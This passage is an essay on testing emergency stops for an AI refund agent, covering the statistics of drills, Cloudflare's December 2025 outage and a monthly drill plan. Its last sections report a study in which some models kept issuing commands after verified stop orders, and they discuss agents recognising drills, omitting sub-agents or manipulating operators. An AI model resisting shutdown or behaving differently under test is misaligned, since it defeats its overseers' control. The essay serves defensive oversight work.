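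Testing one part often doesn't make up for neglecting another. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* describes an invented valve that gets a full test only every four years and has a 3.2% chance of failing on demand. Testing part of its mechanism every three months lowers this to 1.5%, but even hourly partial tests couldn't bring it below 1.4%. The retailer could have software send a test refund to a closed gateway every hour. But if a fifth of silent failures occur in parts that these tests don't reach, such as staff logins, and staff check those parts once a year, the switch still has about a 5% chance of being broken.

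### What a run of successful drills proves

The 2% figure assumes a failure rate that the retailer doesn't know. It could try to estimate reliability from its drills, but a short run of successes proves little. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, gives the highest failure probability that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with *n* successes and no failures:

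1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If a switch passes 12 drills in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 22%, because a switch that failed 22% of the time would still pass all 12 about one time in 20. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 consecutive successes, or about 25 years of monthly drills. For a large number of drills *n* with no failures, the bound is close to 3 ÷ *n*, which gives a quick estimate of how many drills a target requires.

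The 22% also applies to the moment of a drill, when the switch has gone longest without a check. If failures are equally likely on any day, the average over the month is about 12%.

Industry gets better figures by pooling results from many similar devices, which the retailer cannot do with only one switch. Willis Towers Watson's *How to ensure critical element dependability?* reports a British study of emergency shutdown valves in the North Sea, which failed about 1.2% of their tests. Roughly 120 of the 180 recorded failures were found in testing, which implies about 10,000 tests.

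It could run 300 drills in an afternoon, but the formula assumes independent trials, and repeating the same command on unchanged software mostly repeats the same result. The drills also would not reveal a login that expires next month.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

A long record of success is also weak evidence that an off-switch will work in a new kind of use. Cloudflare (2025) reports that on 5 December 2025 it was changing its firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. An internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the change, so Cloudflare decided to turn it off.

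It used a kill switch it had built to disable misbehaving rules. The switch had worked in several earlier incidents, and staff followed the standard procedure. But they had never applied the switch to a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but code that ran later required a result from every such rule and failed with an error when there was none.

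Cloudflare sent the order at 08:47 UTC through a system that reaches all its servers within seconds. Websites that used an older version of its software together with a standard set of firewall rules began returning errors. These sites accounted for about 28% of the traffic Cloudflare serves. Staff declared an incident at 08:50 after automated alerts, but they didn't reverse the change until 09:11, and traffic recovered a minute later. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says that in both this outage and the one in November, security controls kept staff from tools they needed for the repair.

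The mistake had been in Cloudflare's code for years, and using the kill switch successfully on other rules, however often, would not have revealed it. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), by a reliability engineer, nonetheless defends kill switches because staff need ways to change a system's behaviour when it does something unexpected.

Cloudflare has since built a system that releases such changes gradually and reverses them automatically if errors appear. An emergency stop can't always wait for a gradual release, but the retailer can test each kind of stop order on a small group beforehand.

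### A drill for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer runs the ten cells described earlier, each paying 12 refunds a minute with its own key. Once a month it holds a drill on one of them:

1. The drill leader blocks staff access to the vendor's website and control panel. The model keeps running, so that there is something to stop.
2. Ordinary software adds a few refunds that are $50 too high, payable to test accounts that the retailer owns. Nobody warns the clerk on duty.
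3. The clerk notices the alarm and orders a stop. For the drill, the control service applies her order to one cell, whatever scope she chooses. The leader can remove that limit immediately if a real fault appears.
4. Software records the time of each stage of the stop latency, from the first planted refund to the last one the payment company accepts.
5. Staff try a test refund through the closed gateway with a working key, then another directly at the payment company with the cancelled key. Both should fail. They also block the model's address and check that no fallback model starts paying.
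6. A person who didn't run the shutdown searches for leftover activity. The leader has hidden a scheduled job and a sub-agent's task, each of which would pay $1 to a test account. The search should find both, and neither should have paid.
7. The named approver restarts the cell under the usual restart conditions, and staff check that each waiting customer gets one refund.

Planting a fault matters because a drill that started with the clerk's order would leave out detection and decision, which took 360 of the 454 seconds in the earlier example.

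The retailer should vary the cell, the clerk, the hour and the kind of stop from month to month, and keep a list of combinations it has never tried. Such a list would have included Cloudflare's "execute" rule. Lu also calls for a fresh check whenever the relevant configuration changes, so the retailer should run an extra drill when it adopts a new framework version or changes payment company.

Large companies may need to build up to this. Cloudflare started with small teams before holding a drill for more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026. These staff practised with emergency access routes that only a handful of people could use before. By then, the company had also developed backup logins for 18 important services.

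The drill record should include the times, the person who ordered the stop, the software and model versions, every refund accepted after the order and anything the search missed. Clerks, engineers and an internal auditor should see all of it. The auditor is needed because the team that maintains the switch has an interest in calling a poor result a pass. The manager responsible for the agent should get a list of failures with a deadline for each repair, and the vendor should get the failures that concern its service. The agent should have no access to the record, because it could learn from it what a drill looks like.

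### The objection to live drills

Cloudflare's outage is the best argument against drills in production, because the company used its off-switch when nothing was wrong with its customers' traffic and broke more than a quarter of it. But the damage came from sending an untested command to every server. Sending the same command to one server would have produced the same error there and affected far fewer customers.

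For the retailer, a 20-minute drill on one cell delays 240 refunds and costs $480. Drilling monthly instead of yearly costs an extra $5,280 a year, excluding staff time, and lowers the chance of a broken switch from 21% to 2%. If a broken switch would let the overpayments continue for another hour, costing $72,000, the extra drills save about $13,700 on average in each emergency. They cover their cost if such an emergency happens at least once every two and a half years.

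This calculation fails for systems where a halt can kill someone. HSE notes that some safety equipment, such as the canisters that suppress explosions, can't be tested without destroying it. An ambulance service can rehearse on a copy of its system, or halt the live agent only after the standby has taken over, but neither method tests a sudden stop under real conditions.

Drills can also teach staff to ignore alarms. OpenAI's on-call staff traced the June 2026 alert to a test and let it run, and a clerk who expects a drill every month might do the same. The retailer should have her treat every alarm as real and leave the drill leader to end the exercise.

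### An agent that behaves differently under test

A drill shows how an agent behaved on one occasion, but its behaviour may depend on the task and the wording of the order. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a stop order partway through recordings of programming work and had seven models continue from there. The models could check a signature to confirm that the order was genuine. One model, Qwen 3.8 27B, failed to comply in 0.9% of cases on one set of tasks and 11.7% on another. On recordings of real developers' sessions, its failure rate was 6.1% overall and 18.2% when the order was simply to stop now.

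In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures to comply came after a signature check had confirmed to the model that the order was genuine. On the standard tasks, most models that failed to comply issued the next command without refusing or asking for a delay, so a drill that looked only for refusals would miss these failures.

The agent may also recognise a drill. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The standard tasks scored about 0.95 and 0.98. The developers' sessions scored 0.43 before the stop order and 0.79 with it, so the order made them look more like tests. But transcripts from real use, collected for comparison, scored 0.81, so the sessions with the order looked no more like tests than real use did. The scores also come from outside judges and don't show whether the tested models noticed a test or changed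 their behaviour because of it.

A successful drill is therefore good evidence that the gateway and the key work, since they block refunds whatever the agent does. It is much weaker evidence that the agent would report a problem honestly or hand over a full list of its sub-agents. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own method, which would give a perfect score to an agent that manipulated its operator into never ordering a stop.

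The retailer can make its drills harder for the agent to recognise by adding the planted refunds after the agent has done its work and by sending the stop order to the control service, where the agent can't read it. Staff can also compare the agent's reports during drills with its reports before unplanned stops, which happen about three times a week, counting the mistaken ones. This comparison could reveal that the agent reports everything during drills but leaves things out at other times, which drills alone would not show.
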